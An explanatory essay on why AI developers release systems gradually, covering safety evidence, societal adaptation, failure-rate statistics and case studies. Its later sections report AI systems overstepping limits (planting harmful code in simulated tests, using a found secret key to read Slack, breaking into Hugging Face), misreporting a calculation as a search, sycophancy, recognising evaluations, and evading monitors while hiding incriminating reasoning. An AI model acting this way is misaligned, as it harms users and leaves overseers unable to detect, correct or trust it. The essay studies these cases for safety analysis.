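# Safety Evidence and Societal Adaptation: Two Reasons for Releasing AI Gradually

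## What are the two reasons for releasing AI gradually?

Gradual release means making an artificial intelligence (AI) capability available in steps, either by widening access to one model or by releasing a series of successively stronger models. AI developers argue that this helps them learn about safety and gives society time to adapt. *How we think about safety and alignment*, a 2025 statement by OpenAI, includes both reasons. It says that OpenAI releases its systems one after another to "enrich our understanding of safety and misuse, give society time to adapt to changes", and bring people the benefits of AI.

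On the safety-evidence rationale, gradual release is justified because it lets developers learn whether their systems are safe. On the adaptation rationale, it is justified because it gives people and institutions time to adjust. The first depends on developers knowing more about the system at each step, and the second on changes in the world around it, such as a bank rewriting its fraud checks or a school changing its exams. Either can happen without the other. A developer may learn a great deal about a model while courts and employers do nothing, and a well-prepared society can still receive a model with a fault that nobody has found.

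### Forms of gradual release

In a staged release, a developer plans the steps for releasing one model or model family and reviews the results of each step before taking the next. The developer can publish a small version first and larger, more capable versions later. The usual example is GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI released in four sizes over nine months in 2019.

Solaiman (2023), in *The Gradient of Generative AI Release*, puts staged release second in a range of six levels of access. At the first level, nobody outside the developer can use the system. After staged release come hosted access, where people use the model through a website or app; access through an API, an interface that lets other software send requests to the model; downloadable access; and full openness, with training data and code included. Staged release fits awkwardly in this range because it is a way of moving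 between the other levels. The range is most useful for judging which moves a developer can reverse. A developer that hosts a model can close an account or limit requests, but it can't do either once people have downloaded the weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Stability AI first offered its image generator Stable Diffusion in hosted form and planned to publish the weights later, but someone leaked them after 12 days.

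Developers choose a model's audience separately, because they can restrict who uses it at several of these levels. In 2026 Anthropic, a competitor of OpenAI, gave its model Claude Mythos Preview to organisations responsible for critical software, including Amazon Web Services, Apple and Cisco. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* describes the purpose as giving defenders a head start.

A developer can also release a model by function, opening some uses and holding back others. In *Expanding Project Glasswing*, Anthropic says it intends to give many more organisations Mythos-class capabilities, but for specific cyberdefence tasks, which limits the release by both function and audience. *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) proposes much finer limits for AI agents that modify themselves. Its trial stage caps the share of requests an agent's new version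 handles, the tools it may use, the number of times it may use them and the kinds of data it may touch. If the trial goes badly, the operator restores the old version, but this does not undo anything the agent has already done outside the system, such as sending a payment.

Finally, a developer can release a series of successive models, which OpenAI calls iterative deployment. Each model may go to the whole public on its first day, so how gradual the process is depends on the size of the jump between models and the time between releases. Release need not keep pace with development. *Dario Amodei Wants to Pace A.I* (2026), an opinion article in Observer, recommends that laboratories keep building at full speed and slow only the broad release of models. A developer that follows this advice may be using a far stronger model for its own work than the public has seen.

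### The two arguments

*Democratising AI* (Seger, Ovadya and colleagues, 2023) had already distinguished the two benefits. The paper examines what AI companies mean when they promise to "democratise" the technology, and one goal it considers is feedback. Wide use shows developers how people use and misuse a product in settings the developers could not have tested or imagined, and they can then improve the model and guard against new misuse. The paper adds that feedback and staged release may also give societies time and notice to adapt and to harden vulnerable systems and institutions. The two benefits go to different parties and require different parties to act, developers in the first case and societies in the second. Yet the paper discusses both under a single heading about feedback for better and safer AI, and gives the point about society only one sentence.

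Set out in full, the safety-evidence rationale runs as follows.

1. Some failures appear when people use a system, and a limited release brings them out while the harm is still small.
2. The developer, or someone who reports to the developer, notices them.
3. What the developer learns also holds for the next step, whether that is a wider audience or a stronger model.
4. The developer can still act on the finding, by repairing the system or by delaying, narrowing or cancelling the next step.

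If all four hold, a developer that releases in steps will make safer decisions than one that releases everything at once or relies only on its own tests.

The adaptation rationale has different premises.

1. Each step gives people outside the company notice of what AI systems can do.
2. The spacing between steps is long enough for a response.
3. People and institutions use that time to prepare.

If these hold, society meets each level of capability in better condition than if the same total change had arrived in one jump.

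The first premise about safety evidence is easy to accept too quickly. *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* (Gans, 2024) uses a two-period economic model to show how much depends on it. A planner starts with a probability μ that the technology is harmful and chooses a scale of adoption x between 0 and 1. If the technology is harmful, the harm becomes visible in the first period with probability x. If no harm appears in that period, the planner's probability falls to μ(1 − x) / (μ(1 − x) + 1 − μ). A planner who starts at 30%, adopts at half scale and sees no harm ends at about 18%, while adoption at full scale would have revealed whether the technology was harmful.

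In this model, the planner learns more from a larger release, so learning from use generally favours faster adoption. If the planner can reverse adoption, the best first step is either full adoption or none. If adoption is hard to undo, a partial first step can be best. The need for evidence is therefore a reason to release AI, and it becomes a reason to release it gradually when mistakes are hard to reverse.

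Release may also be unnecessary for learning. Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, find that society does best to adopt a technology gradually when it can learn about the risks over time. Gans points out that this learning, which he calls "lab learning", happens in their model whether or not anyone adopts the technology. How much a developer can actually learn in the laboratory will depend on the kind of failure.

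The fourth premise is that evidence can change a decision. *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2026) proposes a policy in which a regulator first chooses between immediate release and a trial in a sandbox, a closed test environment. After a trial, the regulator chooses between public release and withdrawal. *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (2023) gives a similar practical rule for a developer considering publishing its weights. The developer first offers successively larger versions through an API. If it has to add many safety measures between versions, it should expect malicious use after publication, because anyone who has the weights can remove those measures. A developer that would go ahead whatever the trial showed cannot justify gradual release by the safety evidence it produces.

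On adaptation, Altman (2026) writes in *Our principles* that society must contend with each successive level of AI capability and that this takes time. Who gets advance notice depends on how a model is released. The 2026 essay *Beware delaying public deployment* argues that full public release is valuable because it reveals what models can really do and makes society aware of it, and that releasing them only to a few chosen partners misses most of this benefit. That seems right for employers, voters and schools, but less clearly right for a security team with a list of flaws to repair, which needs some weeks with the model before attackers get it.

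*Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) distinguishes the two arguments most exactly. In its model, a technology is in one of two states, good or bad, and nobody knows which. A regulator and a firm learn about the state "by doing", as the firm scales the technology up, and "by waiting", because some side effects appear only after enough time has passed. This learning changes their beliefs but not the state. Koh and Sanguanmoo then add another reason to go slowly, which is that time allows people to build institutions or technical remedies. They represent this by letting the state change from bad to good, at a rate that stays level or falls as the technology spreads, since harms at large scale are harder to mitigate. Adaptation therefore reduces the danger itself, while evidence only improves the estimate of it. Waiting can do both, which helps explain why people so often give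 the two reasons together.

### Misuse, misalignment and disruption

Which reason matters more depends on where the harm comes from. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), an essay by the head of Anthropic, distinguishes between loss of control, misuse and economic disruption, and OpenAI's statement separates much the same three sources.

An AI system is misaligned when it pursues aims or behaves in ways that its developers and users did not intend, for instance when an agent deletes a customer's files to finish a task sooner. The fault is in the system, and the developer has to find it before fixing it, so safety evidence is the main reason for gradual release in this case. Preparation outside the company can limit the damage, but it does not reveal the fault to the developer.

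In the opposite case, a system causes disruption while working as intended. A translation model that translates perfectly may still put translators out of work. More testing will not remove this harm, because the model has no defect to fix. The only reason for gradual release that applies here is giving society time to adapt, though using the model does show who is losing work and how fast.

Both reasons apply to misuse, the harm that people deliberately cause with an AI system. The damage a criminal can do with a model that writes phishing emails depends on how readily the model helps, which the developer can study and change, and on how well banks and their customers recognise fraud, which they can improve if they have time. In some cases, neither reason supports moving gradually towards general access. Seger and colleagues give the example of an AI tool for drug discovery that someone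 could use to design toxins. Few people need such a tool and the harm could be severe, so permanently restricting it to selected users may be the better policy.

### Two test questions

Two questions show which reason supports a particular plan for gradual release. Would gradual release still be worth its drawbacks if everyone knew the system was safe? Would it still be worth them if society were fully prepared? The drawbacks exist in both cases, and *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* lists lost market share for the developer and delayed benefits for users. "Safe" must mean here that the system behaves as intended and that its safeguards hold against misuse. If it meant that release would cause no harm of any kind, the answer to the first question would always be no.

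A company that has built an AI agent to handle phone calls for banks can start with one bank and add the rest over two years, or offer the agent to all of them on the same day.

Suppose everyone knows that the agent is safe and never invents a policy, reveals an account or obeys a fraudster. Launching it on a single day would still put many call-centre workers out of their jobs at once. *Inefficient Automation* (Beraja and Zorzi, 2025) models this kind of situation. In the model, displaced workers move into new jobs slowly and cannot borrow enough to live on in the meantime, and firms ignore this when they decide to automate. The government does best to slow automation, even if it places no value on equality. This argument does not depend on any fault in the machines, so there can be a reason to slow down even when the agent is safe. However, the paper studies a government that taxes automation,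 which leaves open whether a developer's release schedule is a good way to slow it.

Now suppose that society is fully prepared. The workers have other jobs waiting, and the bank regulator has staff who understand such agents. But nobody knows whether the agent will reveal account details to a caller with a convincing story. Starting with one bank limits the damage and exposes the fault, so the answer to the second question can also be yes. This may justify only a short interval, long enough for unusual calls to come in and for someone to read the records. If a sandbox with actors as callers would expose the same faults, the answer becomes no.

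For Claude Mythos Preview, which is very good at finding software flaws, the answer to both questions was plausibly yes. The head start for defenders gave society time to adapt. Anthropic also planned, in a passage quoted by the programmer Simon Willison, to test new safeguards on a less dangerous model before making Mythos-class models widely available. This step was meant to gather safety evidence, and it would have made sense even if defenders had already fixed every flaw.

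### Other motives for release

The last item in OpenAI's sentence, bringing people the benefits of AI, belongs to neither rationale. Taken alone, it is a reason to release a system to everyone immediately, since every intermediate step keeps some people waiting. The need for revenue is another reason to release early. Mint's opinion article *Data-centre slowdown* argues that the enormous sums laboratories invest in computing power put them under pressure to show more income quickly.

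Wide access is another aim, which Altman connects with preventing a few companies from holding all the power over AI. It differs from spreading the benefits. Seger and colleagues point out that a small group could use a restricted drug-discovery system under controlled conditions while the medicines it produced went to anyone who needed them.

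## How can release show whether a system is safe?

In the earlier example, an AI agent that answers phones for banks is launched at one bank before the rest. That launch can show whether the agent is safe for the other banks only if six steps all work: exposure to uses that could bring out a fault, failure, detection, diagnosis, repair and the decision on the next release. If any step breaks down, the first bank's customers have run the risk but the developer has learned little from it.

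### Where the process breaks down

A small release only shows how a system handles the people who happen to use it. The first bank's callers may mostly ask for their balance. Fraudsters have little reason to study an agent used by one small bank, and a fraudster who does find a weakness may not exploit it until fifty banks use the agent.

Even with the right callers, a trial may not reveal the agent's failures. Some are too rare to appear in a small trial, and others take years to do any harm, as when a customer follows bad pension advice.

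Detection depends on what the developer can see and what it counts as a failure. The developer can read the logs of a model it hosts, but it can't see what people do with downloaded weights. Customers may never find out that the agent misinformed them, and those it flattered will probably rate the call highly.

Even after someone notices a failure, its cause can be unclear. If a bank's AI agent reads a caller someone else's balance, the agent may have misidentified the caller, or the bank's database may have given it the wrong record. A developer that guesses wrong will fix the wrong thing. A retrained model is also in some respects a new system, so a fix can introduce new faults, and the developer has to start the model's safety record again.

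The people who decide on the next launch usually have mixed evidence, such as good scores on most tests and a few worrying transcripts, and a launch date to meet. They can easily treat this evidence as permission to launch unless they decided beforehand which results would stop them.

### What a clean record is worth

Suppose the agent takes n calls and nobody sees it fail. If every call has the same chance p of failure, independently of the others, the chance of n clean calls is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the value of p at which this chance drops to 5%. Solving (1 − p)^n = 0.05 gives p ≈ −ln(0.05)/n ≈ 2.996/n, or about 3/n.

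Medical researchers call this the rule of three and use it when a trial has found no cases of a suspected side effect. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide to assessing such trials, recommends that before anyone calls a drug safe, they ask how thorough the methods for detecting harm were, and how many patients the researchers studied and for how long.

The formula can account for failures that people miss. If people detect only a share d of all failures, the chance that a call produces a detected failure is p × d. If n calls produce no detected failures, the upper bound on p × d is about 3/n, so the upper bound on the true failure rate p is about 3/(nd).

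| | Every failure detected (d = 1) | One failure in ten detected (d = 0.1) |
|---|---|---|
| Upper bound after 1 million uses with no observed failure | 3 per million | 30 per million |
| Failures in 1 billion uses at that rate | 3,000 | 30,000 |

A detection share of one in ten is a reasonable value to try. *Aspects to consider in causality assessment of safety signals* recommends that drug-safety analysts repeat their calculations with the observed cases multiplied by up to ten, to allow for under-reporting. Multiplying a count of zero changes nothing, so d has to enter through the bound. User complaints are also a poor basis for estimating a rate, because they have the same problem as voluntary reports of side effects from doctors and patients. According to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, regulatory guidance advises against using such reports to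 calculate how common a side effect is.

The bound is easy to misread as an estimate. Winkler, Smith and Fryback, in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems*, warn that using such upper bounds to be conservative can lead to worse decisions when the numbers go into further calculations. They prefer a Bayesian analysis, which starts from what is already known about the failure rate (the prior) and updates it with the data. The choice of prior matters a good deal when the data contain no failures. After a million clean uses, a prior that treats every rate from 0 to 1 as equally likely gives an average estimate of about one failure per million. The Jeffreys prior, another common way of expressing ignorance, gives half that. A developer whose previous agent leaked an account once in 100,000 calls should use that record when choosing a prior.

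The formula also assumes that calls are independent, which is often untrue in real use. A million calls from a few thousand regular customers contain less information than a million calls from different people. Once an attacker finds a phrase that works, others will copy it, so failures come in clusters. The bound applies only to the system people used and the conditions they used it in, so it may not hold for a new model.

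The most serious limit is the number of uses required. A failure that occurs once in ten million uses has about a 90% chance of not appearing in a trial of one million, yet it would occur about a hundred times in a billion uses. To bring the bound on the failure rate down to one in a billion, a developer would need three billion uses with no observed failure if people notice every failure, or thirty billion if they notice one in ten. Popular systems do reach such numbers, but by then the release is no longer small. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) contrasts tests of hundreds or thousands of queries with deployed models that process billions a day.

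A limited release is likely to reveal common failures but may miss rare ones. This is tolerable when each failure does modest harm. When a single failure could be catastrophic, a trial with no observed failures is much less reassuring than it appears.

### What releases have taught

OpenAI's release of GPT-2 in 2019 produced a good deal of evidence, though most of it did not come from public use. The company published a version with 124 million parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model) in February, one with 355 million in May, one with 774 million in August and the full model, with 1.5 billion, in November. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) describes what OpenAI and its partners learned in those nine months.

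Researchers at Cornell University picked readable fake news articles written by the models and showed them to people. Readers found articles from the 355-million version credible about 66% of the time and those from the two larger versions about 75% of the time, which was statistically similar to real *New York Times* articles. A follow-up study without hand-picking also found a smaller difference between the two largest models than between the 355-million and 774-million versions. These results were useful for the last decision because they suggested that publishing the largest model would add less danger than the previous step had.

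OpenAI also tested whether software could recognise GPT-2's writing. On an equal mix of human and machine-made samples, a simple classifier was right 88% of the time when the smallest model wrote the machine text and 74% when the largest did. A stronger detector, built on a different language model, RoBERTa, reached about 95% on the largest. Accuracy varied with the method of generating the text, and an adversary could retrain GPT-2 to make detection harder.

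None of these experiments needed a public release. OpenAI had the models and gave four research organisations access under legal agreements or through a secure interface. One of them, a centre on terrorism at the Middlebury Institute, retrained GPT-2 on extremist writing and found that the model could then produce text consistent with the ideology in that writing. The delay between model sizes gave the researchers time to work, but they would have had that time even if the public had received nothing until November.

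Public release showed what people would build, such as tools for completing code and correcting grammar. It also let OpenAI look for misuse, though poorly. Because people could download the weights, the company had no logs of how they used the model, so it watched public forums, including some with a history of spreading disinformation. It found people discussing misuse, but most had little technical understanding, and it saw no sign that they were writing the necessary code. Solaiman and colleagues acknowledge that this method could miss governments and sophisticated criminals, who had the most resources to misuse the model. The detection share d was unknown overall and probably lowest for these actors. Even so, OpenAI listed the minimal evidence of misuse among its reasons for publishing the larger versions, a decision that later became part of a dispute over whether the caution had been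 necessary.

OpenAI could see much more of how people used its models once it hosted them. In June 2020 it opened an API to GPT-3, the successor to GPT-2, first for a small group of users. OpenAI's *Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse* (2022) is the best account of a developer learning something unexpected from a release. The company had prepared mainly for misleading political content from GPT-3 and malicious software from Codex, a model that writes code. It later stopped hundreds of actors who were using GPT-3 for a much wider range of purposes, including promoting dubious medical products and acting out racist fantasies.

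Releasing GPT-3 showed OpenAI that one of its safeguards rested on a mistaken guess. Past influence operations had relied on people writing long misleading articles, so the company limited the length of GPT-3's output. When it tried longer outputs with a small number of customers, it found that the limits had little effect on policy violations. It came to suspect that short posts that spread or boost misleading content were the greater risk. Existing academic benchmarks often failed to reflect the misuse OpenAI was seeing, so the company built its own classifiers for prohibited content and also used them to filter the training data.

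However, OpenAI does not say how many actors it missed, so we cannot tell what share the hundreds it detected represent. Spammers are easy to notice because they produce a lot of text, while a careful propagandist might send only a few requests that look like ordinary copywriting. The misuse OpenAI found may therefore differ from the misuse it feared partly because some kinds are easier to detect. OpenAI itself asks what kinds of incident it might still be missing.

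In April 2025, a small trial failed to detect sycophancy in a ChatGPT update, but full-scale release revealed it. OpenAI had updated GPT-4o, a model in the chatbot, and the new version was markedly sycophantic. It flattered people and also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

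*Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) explains why testing did not stop the update. Offline evaluations, which test a model on fixed sets of prompts, generally looked good. So did an A/B test, in which OpenAI gave the new version to a small number of users and compared their reactions with those of other users. OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI launched it because the users in the A/B test seemed to like it.

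The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. OpenAI then watched early usage and internal signals, including user feedback, and by Sunday could see that something was wrong. That night the company changed the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives before each conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

The A/B test was a small staged release, and it failed because it measured whether people liked the answers. People tend to like a sycophantic model, so the failure showed up as success in the results. The fault was not rare, but this made d close to zero for that measure, so a larger sample would not have helped.

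OpenAI was less sure of the cause of the sycophancy than of the problem itself. It suspected that several changes, each of which had looked beneficial alone, had together weakened the signal that kept sycophancy in check. One of these changes was a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. If OpenAI was right, this kind of feedback misled the company both in training the model and in judging it.

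The decision to launch was also a mistake, because testers had raised a concern before anyone outside the company received the update. OpenAI later promised to treat behaviour and personality problems as reasons to block a launch, even when the metrics look good. It also added tests for sycophancy and proposed an optional early phase for users willing to give direct feedback. The full release revealed the fault within days, but OpenAI could have avoided most of the public's exposure to it by acting on its testers' doubts.

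### Evidence without public release

Trusted testers can provide some of the evidence that public release provides, as GPT-2's research partners did. They can also run tests that would be unacceptable with real users. Before OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute tested it on simulated cybersecurity challenges where internet access appeared to be on by accident. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that in 60 of 499 runs the model took malicious actions outside the task, such as trying to plant harmful code in other people's open-source software. When the instructions more explicitly ruled out internet access, it did so in 2 of 500 runs. All the targets were simulated, so the institute found a serious failure without harming anyone.

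But the model sometimes recognised that its surroundings were fake, and the institute could not yet say how much this affected its behaviour. Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, had the same difficulty in its own three-day evaluation of Astra. At one setting, the model mentioned being tested in 41.1% of samples. Apollo concluded that low rates of misbehaviour in its tests were not substantial evidence about the model's alignment either way. This problem is absent or much smaller when the model is used by real users.

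Internal deployment exposes a model to real work. The developer can keep complete logs, and its employees know whom to tell when something goes wrong. OpenAI restricted internal use of Astra for a period before giving more staff access to it as a coding agent, with monitoring that could alert a person to stop the work. The company says this experience shaped the safeguards for the public launch, including a monitoring system based on the internal one. But employees are a narrow sample of users, because they write a lot of software and few of them are committing fraud or going through a mental health crisis.

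Keeping a model inside the company does not prevent all harm to outsiders either. The testing organisation METR reported in August 2026 that OpenAI's agents had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a cybersecurity evaluation in July. OpenAI had not released the agents to the public for that task. It later tightened its controls on training and evaluation.

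A developer can also test a new model on past conversations before releasing it. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes the method. The company takes recent conversations, removes the old model's last reply from each, and has the new model write a replacement. It then counts the faults in the new replies to predict how often they will occur after release. If the company releases the model, it can check the forecast by repeating the count on the model's real conversations.

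Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, tested replay on about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from four releases of GPT-5 models. They tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour, and the typical forecast was wrong by a factor of 1.5. When the frequency of a misbehaviour changed by at least that factor, replay predicted the direction of the change in 12 of 13 cases, compared with 7 of 13 for OpenAI's usual set of difficult prompts. Models also largely failed to recognise replayed conversations as tests. When asked to tell real conversations from tests, GPT-5.2 labelled 5.4% of real conversations, 5.1% of replayed ones and almost all traditional evaluations as tests.

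The audit would also have caught a fault that nobody was looking for. GPT-5.1 sometimes used its web browser as a calculator and presented this to the user as a search, which OpenAI calls "calculator hacking". In hindsight, the replayed conversations contained this behaviour before the model's release. This is one case, and the behaviour was fairly common, so it doesn't show that replay would catch most new faults.

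For GPT-5.4, however, replay was no more accurate overall than assuming that the new model would misbehave as often as the previous one, though it did better where rates had changed a lot. Its worst forecast was 1.7 cases of calculator hacking per 100,000 replies, when the actual rate was 35.2. Williams and colleagues attribute most of the large errors to differences between the simulated environment and the real one, which engineers may be able to reduce. Changes in users' habits in response to a more capable model are harder to simulate. Replay also cannot measure anything that happens less than about once in 200,000 messages.

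Agents are harder to replay than chatbots because they act on files and websites that have since changed, and running an untested model on the live versions would be dangerous. OpenAI therefore has another language model imitate the responses of the agent's tools. For Astra, it replayed 54,218 tasks that its employees had given to Codex, its coding agent, and had both Astra and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, write the final turn. An automated monitor rated each result for misaligned behaviour on a scale from 0 to 4. Level 3 is behaviour that a reasonable user would not expect and would strongly object to, such as deleting stored data without asking.

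| Replay of 54,218 internal Codex tasks | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Flags at level 3 or above | 73 (0.135%) | 34 (0.063%) |
| Flags at level 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Runs in which the model's reasoning showed awareness of being evaluated | 2.8% | 9.6% |

In one of the flagged cases, a user asked Astra to investigate duplicate notifications. Astra found a secret access key in a running service and used it to read Slack messages without authorisation. Engineers learn much more from such cases than from a percentage, because they can see what to repair.

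The halving of serious flags is encouraging, and it remained when OpenAI excluded cases where either model showed signs of recognising a test. The monitor also raised no level-4 flags, which are reserved for actions that form part of a broader misaligned plan, but this supports a much weaker conclusion. By the rule of three, finding none in 54,218 tasks is compatible with a true rate of up to 55 per million if the monitor catches every case, and up to about 550 per million if it catches one in ten. OpenAI treats the simulation mainly as evidence about risk inside the company, since outside users bring different tasks. It also says that seeing no failures in its alignment tests does not establish reliability in other settings.

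The monitor may also be catching a smaller share of misbehaviour. It judges a model partly by its chain of thought, the reasoning the model writes before it answers. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for Astra reports that the model is less likely than its predecessor to put incriminating information there. When testers instructed Astra to avoid detection, it could sometimes complete acts of sabotage without triggering the internal monitors. Fewer flags could therefore mean better behaviour, worse detection, or both. Public release would not resolve this, because OpenAI uses a similar monitor there.

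Jones and colleagues describe a way to study rare failures using tests in which no failure has occurred yet. A query that gets a safe answer in a test may still have a small chance of getting a dangerous one. They call this chance the query's elicitation probability, and researchers can measure it, for instance by repeating the query many times. If query i has probability pᵢ, the chance of at least one dangerous answer across n queries, each asked once, is 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ). A few queries with unusually high probabilities often account for much of this risk.

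Their method takes the ten highest probabilities in a test set and converts each to a score, −log(−log p). Extreme-value theory, the statistics of maxima, suggests that the highest scores should rise roughly in a straight line with the logarithm of the number of queries. The researchers fit that line and extend it to the number of queries they expect after release. They tested this on requests for instructions to make dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 queries to forecast the worst case among 90,000, the forecast was within a factor of ten of the truth 86% of the time. Across a wider range of settings the figure was 72%, and about a third of forecasts were too low, which would make a system look safer than it is.

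A forecast with a margin as wide as a factor of ten is still far more informative than a count of zero failures. The forecasts assume that queries after release will resemble those in the test and that attackers will not adapt to the model's answers. They can account for failures that the test missed because it was too small, but not for failures in kinds of use that the test left out.

### If testing before release were good enough

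Given these substitutes, one could argue that staged release adds little. If a developer can draw out a model's dangerous capabilities in tests, leaves a margin for error, makes the safeguards hard to break and monitors for abuse, a small first audience will discover little more. The argument for skipping stages is stronger when each model is only slightly more capable than the last, because earlier releases will already have revealed most of what a staged release would show.

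These conditions are demanding, and even a careful developer like OpenAI can miss them. A test for sycophancy would probably have caught the GPT-4o fault, but OpenAI did not have one in its launch process. The argument is also weaker for a large jump in capability, because the developer has less reason to trust that earlier releases revealed the new model's risks. For example, OpenAI calls Astra a significant step up in cyber capabilities and its first model to reach the level it labels Critical.

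Still, the argument is right that internal testing should come first, because a developer should not use the public to find a fault that a week of testing would expose. Staged release is most useful when nobody knows what to test for, as with the medical spam that OpenAI had not planned for in 2020. Even then, developers learn from people using the system, and starting small helps only if someone examines the early cases before the next group of users arrives.

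Testing also depends on past releases more than the argument implies. Replay requires conversations with an earlier model, so it can't be used to test the first system of its kind. When Williams and colleagues used public chat records instead, the average error in their forecasts rose from a factor of 1.75 to 2.44. They know that their forecast for calculator hacking was 21 times too low only because OpenAI released GPT-5.4 and they could count how often it happened.

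## When does evidence from one release fail to apply to the next system?

After the bank agent has handled calls for a year without incident, its developer builds a stronger version that can also move money between accounts. How much the old agent's record counts in favour of the new one depends on why that record was clean. If the old agent turned fraudsters away because of its training, and the new agent had the same training, part of the record probably carries over. But the old agent had no way to send money, so the fact that it never sent a customer's money to the wrong person is no evidence that the new agent will avoid that mistake.

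In its 2025 statement on safety and alignment, OpenAI calls lessons from earlier models and other training methods "useful but not definitive" for future systems. Such lessons can mislead a developer if the next model has new abilities, if people use it in new settings, if its worst failures appear only when the stakes are high, or if it behaves differently when it detects a test. Smaller steps between releases help a good deal with some of these problems but hardly at all with others.

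### New abilities

A model may have a good safety record because it refrains from causing harm or because it is unable to cause it. Only restraint might carry over to a stronger model. According to OpenAI's safety overview, GPT-6 Astra, given suitable tools, can find new vulnerabilities in many well-defended systems and work out how to exploit them without step-by-step human direction. GPT-5.6 Sol could not do this at that level, so a clean record from Sol is weak evidence of how a model with this ability would behave.

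The 13 large shifts in the replay study by Williams and colleagues show that even everyday faults become more or less common from one model to the next. A developer can look for such changes by using the old model's record to write down, before release, how often it expects each fault to occur, then counting the faults after release. Tests of ability give an earlier warning. If the new model completes tasks that the old one always failed, the developer has no record of how a model behaves while doing them.

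Smaller changes between releases help because evidence about one model is more likely to apply to the next when the two are similar. But a modest improvement in a model's reliability can greatly change which tasks it can finish. Suppose an attack on a company's network takes 50 steps and a single mistake ruins it. If the model gets each step right with probability s, independently of the others, it completes the attack with probability s^50. That is about 0.5% at s = 0.90, 8% at 0.95 and 61% at 0.99. A developer who looked only at the score for single steps would see smooth progress from 90% to 99%, while the attack's success went from very unlikely to more likely than not. Real attackers can often recover from a mistake, which makes the change less abrupt.

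The size of the step from one system to the next is also hard to measure. OpenAI's leaders have proposed shared limits on how far AI systems may exceed human abilities, and they favour measuring progress partly by perplexity, a score for how well a model predicts the continuation of a text. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), a Greek news article, reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, cautions that laboratories' scores are hard to compare and that perplexity does not capture the gains from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. Two models could therefore have similar perplexity scores but differ greatly in what they can do.

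### New settings

Evidence can also fail to apply when the model stays the same but its surroundings change. Once OpenAI moves a model from research into internal deployment, employees can give it access to more of the internet and to the company's Slack messages, code and internal infrastructure. This raises the risk, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a Chinese news report on the company's safety policy. Even if the model behaved well in a sealed test environment, it has no record of handling other people's messages.

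Developers can detect this failure by comparing the same model's fault rates in different settings. They can also reduce it by adding one setting at a time. The bank agent could first answer questions about balances, then change addresses, then make small payments. Each step produces evidence about the new setting, so the developer has to infer less from earlier ones.

The largest collection of expert opinion on this kind of staging shows lukewarm support for it. In *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI*, Uuk, Brouwer and colleagues (2024) asked 76 experts to judge 27 measures against four kinds of risk: disruption of critical sectors, damage to democratic processes, harmful bias, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. One measure was to deploy powerful models in stages, with a developer starting with few applications and users and widening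 access through an API as rigorous monitoring increases confidence in the model's safety. The developer must also complete such a release before publishing the weights.

At least 91% of the experts thought each of the 27 measures was technically feasible. Uuk and colleagues then picked out eight priority measures, based on how strongly the experts agreed that each would work across all four risks and how often they included it in their preferred combinations. The eight included risk assessments before deployment (70% to 86% agreement, depending on the risk) and independent audits before deployment (62% to 87%), but not staged deployment. Reporting incidents and sharing information about security threats had the highest agreement, at 70% to 91%. So the experts did value learning from things that go wrong, provided that developers share what happened.

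The surveyed experts gave their opinions on effectiveness after being told to assume that the law required each measure, companies carried it out well and competent regulators oversaw it. Only 7.9% of the sample worked in industry. The ranking is better evidence of which measures experts would prioritize than of how much staged release achieves.

A staged release can give false assurance because developers widen access as they grow more confident, and monitoring that finds no attacks raises their confidence whether the system is safe or attackers are waiting. The incentive to wait can be strong. Suppose a fraudster knows a trick that will work on an AI agent until the developer blocks it. The agent now serves n banks and will later serve N, and the developer has a probability f of fixing the weakness in the meantime. If the gain is proportional to the number of banks, using the trick now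 is worth n and waiting is worth (1 − f)N, so waiting is worth more whenever f is below 1 − n/N. With one bank now and fifty later, the fraudster should wait unless the developer is at least 98% likely to fix the weakness first.

Adding more stages does little about this, since the fraudster can wait until they are over. The developer has to raise f, for example by paying testers to try to defraud the agent while it still serves one bank. Fraudsters may also act early because they need money or fear that a rival will use the same trick, so some of them will attempt fraud during a small trial.

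### Failures that appear only when the stakes are high

An AI system could have aims that lead it to cause harm only when it has enough power to succeed. Similarly, a dishonest employee may handle petty cash perfectly for years and steal only when a million pounds passes through the account. The system's record would be clean at every earlier stage, and the developer could not safely wait to learn from a failure that the record was misleading.

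People who worry about this often say that developers must get AI alignment right on the "first critical try". Eliezer Yudkowsky, who popularized the argument, grants that developers can learn a lot from weaker systems. But he argues that if they misalign a system powerful enough to kill everyone, nobody can learn from the mistake and try again.

In *On first critical tries in AI alignment* (2024), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith points out that any action is a critical try if a false assumption behind it would be disastrous. Drinking from a bottle of water is a critical try because someone could have poisoned it, but poison is so unlikely that this is no reason to worry. A step with no second chance is therefore alarming only if it also has a substantial chance of failure.

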